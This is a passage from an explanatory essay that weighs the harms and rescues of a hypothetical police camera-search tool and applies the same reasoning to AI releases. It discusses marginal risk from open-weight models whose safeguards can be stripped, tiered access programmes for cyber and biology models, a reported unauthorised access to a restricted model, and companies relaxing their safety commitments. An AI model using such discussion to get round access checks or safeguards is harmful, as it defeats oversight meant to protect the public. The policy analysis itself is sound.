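| 1,000 harms | 2,360 | 1,000 | Urgent only |
| 5,000 harms | 11,960 | 13,000 | All searches |

For someone who thinks a rescue outweighs 1,000 harms, full deployment passes the test of 667 but is much worse than the narrow permission. She might never consider the narrower option if the police offer her only a yes or no, as with the warrant rule. The missile-defence carve-out was a narrow permission of this kind.

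The other 980,000 searches probably have benefits besides rescues, such as finding burglars and stolen cars. For someone who thinks a rescue outweighs 100 harms, those benefits would have to outweigh about 1,900 harms to justify the wider permission. If the searches led to 950 arrests that officers would not otherwise have made, each arrest would have to outweigh two harms, which it may well do. But the police would then be using burglaries to justify the wider permission, and they should present figures about burglaries instead of a story about a child.

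### When the numbers are uncertain

A real board would not know that exactly three in ten credited rescues were added. If the true share were one in ten, the urgent searches would cause 50 harms per added rescue and the others 9,800. If it were nine in ten, the urgent searches would cause about six and the others about 1,090. So anyone who would accept more than 50 but fewer than 1,090 harms for one added rescue should choose the narrow permission in either case, without having to settle the share first.

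The number of harms is also uncertain. If it could be five times higher or lower than estimated, and the added share could still be anywhere from one in ten to nine in ten, the range of agreement disappears. Someone who thinks a rescue outweighs 230 harms should then prefer no tool under the most pessimistic figures and full deployment under the most optimistic. She would do better to pay for an audit than to argue about how much a child's life is worth.

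The figure of 3,270 is especially uncertain because it rests on only two credited rescues. A long-run average of about 0.2 to seven rescues a year could produce two in a single year by chance. The true number of harms per added rescue could therefore be as low as 900 or as high as 27,000, even if every other assumption were correct. Several years of records would narrow this range.

Treating all harms as equal also hides differences in how serious they are. Suppose that 1,900 of the 1,960 harms from other searches are short delays and 60 are serious, such as a stop at gunpoint or a stalker finding his victim. Someone who refuses to add up small harms can leave out the delays, but she still has to weigh 100 serious harms against each added rescue.

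#### A leak of every driver's movements

Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each year that somebody steals the stored recordings, exposing all two million residents. If each exposure counts as one harm, the risk adds 2,000 harms a year on average.

Limiting the police to urgent searches would not reduce this risk, because the cameras would still have to record everyone. The narrow permission would now cause 2,040 harms for 2.4 added rescues, or 850 harms per rescue. Someone who thinks a rescue outweighs 100 harms should therefore reject even the narrow permission.

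Deleting the recordings sooner would help much more. An urgent search mostly needs recent footage, so the police could delete everything after a week. If that cut the expected harm from a leak by 95%, the narrow permission would cause about 58 harms per added rescue and would be worth having again.

If the chance of a leak were one in 100,000 instead, the risk would add only 20 harms a year. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely. But the loss from a leak would be irreversible, so the board could reasonably insist on early deletion without agreeing on the odds, provided that this would prevent few rescues.

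### The marginal-risk test for open-weight models

AI developers make a similar comparison when they decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. To judge the marginal risk of a release, developers can use a test from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who divided it into six parts:

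- what the threat is and who poses it
- how much of that risk exists already
- what defences exist
- how much risk the open model adds
- how easily new defences could deal with the addition
- what the analysis assumes and how uncertain it is

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The dangers those six described may still be real, but the studies had not shown that open models made them worse.

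Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to two threats. They judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers automatically finding software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. But they thought open models added considerably to the risk from fake sexual images, because the models let people with no expertise make such images of specific women.

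A marginal-risk estimate that was right when made can be out of date two years later. The judgment about software flaws assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. By November 2026, Britain's cyber security agency was reporting a marked rise in attacks, some using cheap open models.

The test also addresses only the risk side of the board's decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it gives no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, and that it doesn't count what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. For the camera tool, the test would include the extra harms from a wider permission but not the extra rescues.

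#### A baseline that keeps rising

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. The best models were within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

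These results can support two conclusions. One more open model added little, because similar ones were already available. But together the models had given almost anyone access to nearly expert-level answers, and a test that compares each model only with previous ones would not detect that.

Suppose each new model increases a risk by 5% compared with the models already available, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher, and after 20 it is more than two and a half times the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can accumulate in this way.

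Some companies now consider their competitors when setting safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can use an equally dangerous one elsewhere. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that a company can easily misjudge a rival's model or its safeguards. Some harms also increase with the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms more people even if the first one was just as bad.

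A council could make the same mistake by reasoning that its cameras would add little harm because the neighbouring towns already have them. If ten towns reason this way, a stalker with access to the cameras can follow a woman across the whole region. The obvious remedy is to compare the surveillance that would exist after each new system is added with the level on a fixed starting date, as well as with the current level.

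*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, partly addresses this problem. It recommends that developers periodically review whether accumulated progress has changed what is safe to release. It also recommends testing what a model can do after a skilled attacker has retrained it, since its behaviour on release day is a poor guide to what it could do then. But it finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

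Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, more people then got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The order matters because Z.AI could have stopped at either earlier stage, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

### Checking who gets the strongest models

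Several AI companies now offer something like the permission for urgent searches. They give most customers a restricted model and give people who pass extra checks a more permissive one.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most security work because that work is dual-use. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can get only the lowest level, and the company works with the US government to review every applicant for the highest. By default, it keeps records of what approved customers do to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access.

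OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The ordinary model refuses to write a working attack on a publicly known flaw. The version for vetted defenders writes one so that they can check their repairs, but it refuses to use the attack on a live website. A third version, for a smaller and more thoroughly vetted group, will help with that too.

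OpenAI has similar rules for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity, keep to the research described in its application, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

#### Does it work?

Defenders can get much of a model's benefit without the company releasing it to everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months. They might have found some of these with other tools.

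There is much less evidence that the restrictions keep bad actors out. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos, members of a private online forum accessed the model without permission, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model. The known harm was small because the intruders reportedly chose not to use the model for cyberattacks.

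An identity check also doesn't reveal what someone intends to do. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of how models handle dangerous biology questions, lists this among the obstacles to restricting access, along with people sharing their passwords. The Kentucky officer accused of tracking a former partner would have passed any identity check, because he was a police officer. A camera network therefore needs checks on the reason for each search as well as the person making it.

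The checks also turn away honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a flaw-finding model and ten of them are criminals. A check that refuses nine of the criminals and 5% of everyone else would turn away about 500 honest applicants. That would be worthwhile if each criminal could use the model to shut down a hospital, but not if the criminals could get an equally good model elsewhere. No company has published the figures needed to make this calculation for a real programme.

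### Other safeguards and the evidence for them

It is better to choose the measures of success before a trial, because police who choose them afterwards can pick whatever improved. Medicine provides some evidence that deciding earlier makes a difference. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials funded by the American government's heart institute. Among those published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main measure in advance, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. Among those published later, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed as well, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

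A measure chosen beforehand is of little use if the organisation it restrains can change it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the campaign group The Midas Project, argues that companies tend not to keep promises that conflict with releasing a product. Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a rule. But in a camera trial, the council should decide when to change the measures, rather than the police, whom the measures restrain.

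London's police publish figures for each facial recognition deployment, but no study shows that this makes surveillance less harmful. The closest evidence comes from hospitals. Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates after heart surgery, and within a few years deaths had fallen by about 40% after adjusting for how ill the patients were. But David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that publishing such figures had led doctors to avoid the sickest patients. Police who have to publish their wrongful stops might likewise record fewer of them, so someone outside the police should check the records.

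**Naming the best alternative.** In an experiment by Shane Frederick and colleagues in 2009, 75% of people said they would buy a video for $14.99. When the option not to buy mentioned that they could spend the money on something else, 55% said they would buy it. Later experiments found the same effect, though usually smaller. A board could therefore list what else the money for the cameras would buy, such as three more detectives for the missing-persons unit.

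Erlandsson found that people paid more attention to the number of patients saved when they compared medical projects side by side, but also that they preferred saving fewer patients now to saving more in the future. A council that sees this year's rescue beside harms spread over the next ten years may therefore still give the later harms too little weight.

An expiry date forces a vote on renewal, but the vote may be a formality unless the people voting have new evidence. The American law that the NSA used to collect phone records had an expiry date from the beginning, and Congress renewed it several times while the public did not know about the collection. In 2015, after Snowden's disclosures and the privacy board's report, Congress let the law lapse briefly and then banned the bulk collection. An audit of an AI system should therefore be scheduled to finish before the system's permission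 runs out.

An officer looking for a missing child shouldn't have to wait for a judge, but someone should review the request afterwards, because officials may be tempted to claim an emergency when there isn't one. In 2007 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had used more than 700 letters claiming urgent circumstances to obtain phone records. In many of them the FBI promised a subpoena that nobody had requested, and it sent some when there was no emergency.

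If officers in the invented system wrongly labelled 100,000 ordinary searches as urgent, the narrow permission would cause about 98 harms per added rescue instead of 17. Somebody outside the unit should therefore review every emergency search, or a random sample, within days. There is reasonable evidence that such feedback helps a little. Noah Ivers and colleagues combined 140 trials in which health workers received reviews of their own work, and found that the workers followed recommended practice about four percentage points more often. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial on police searches.

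### Who chooses how much a rescue counts?

Critics of cost-benefit analysis object that numbers can make a moral choice look like a technical one. How to weight the criteria is one such choice, and it can change the result. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) scored combinations of policies for reducing AI harms by how much harm they would prevent, what they would cost, and how much the public wanted them. With equal weights, their method picked a few cheap and popular policies. When preventing harm counted most, it picked many more.

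Even the unit of harm involves a judgment. Khlaaf and West describe Chauncey Starr's distinction between two ways a society can value harm. It can treat one person disabled for a year as equal to 365 people disabled for a day each, or it can treat the single long disability as worse. Starr thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave such decisions to others. Similarly, a board that counts 2,000 wrongful stops has to ask whether they happened to 2,000 drivers or to 200 drivers ten times each.

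This is a good reason for a board to report thresholds instead of a single score. If the board reports that "the wider permission is worth it if a rescue outweighs 3,270 harms", the council can make that moral judgment itself. With "the system scores 7.2 out of 10", the judgment is already built into the score, and nobody can see how it was made.

### When no number of rescues is enough

Rights may forbid a use even if its total benefit is large. If officers chose whom to stop by race, the council should not permit the practice in exchange for ten more rescues. The board should check whether a use violates rights before it adds up the benefits, because members who had already seen an impressive total might be tempted to find an exception.

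Rights can also weigh against restriction. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must take reasonable steps when they know of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. This duty supports a power to search for a missing child much more strongly than a general power to search for anyone.

### Harms that nobody records

A board that counts only official complaints treats unreported harms as if they never happened. Most people whom an officer secretly looks up never find out, so they cannot complain.

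Random audits can find some of these cases, but they have to be large. If inspectors examine 1,000 randomly chosen searches and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, or 3,000 harms in a million searches, which is more than the example assumed. If they examined 10,000 searches and found no harm, the upper limit would fall to about 300 in a million.

The board could estimate how many people stay away from protests because of the cameras by surveying residents in towns with and without cameras. Until it has the results, it should enter a range in the calculation rather than zero, which is also an estimate and probably a bad one.

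### The cost of waiting

All this checking takes time, and someone may die in the meantime. In June 2026, the US government limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to customers it had approved while it examined the model's security risks. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore its strongest security model to a small group of defenders, two weeks after effectively banning it. Nobody has counted the flaws defenders would have fixed in those two weeks, or the attacks the ban may have prevented.

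For the camera tool, the number of rescues lost by waiting depends on which searches have to wait. Suppose the board needs six months to study the system. Forbidding urgent searches during that time would mean 1.2 fewer rescues on average and would prevent only 20 harms. Forbidding the other searches would mean 0.3 fewer rescues and would prevent 980 harms. The police could therefore start using the cameras to look for missing people immediately, with a review after each search, while the board studies whether the other searches are worth allowing.
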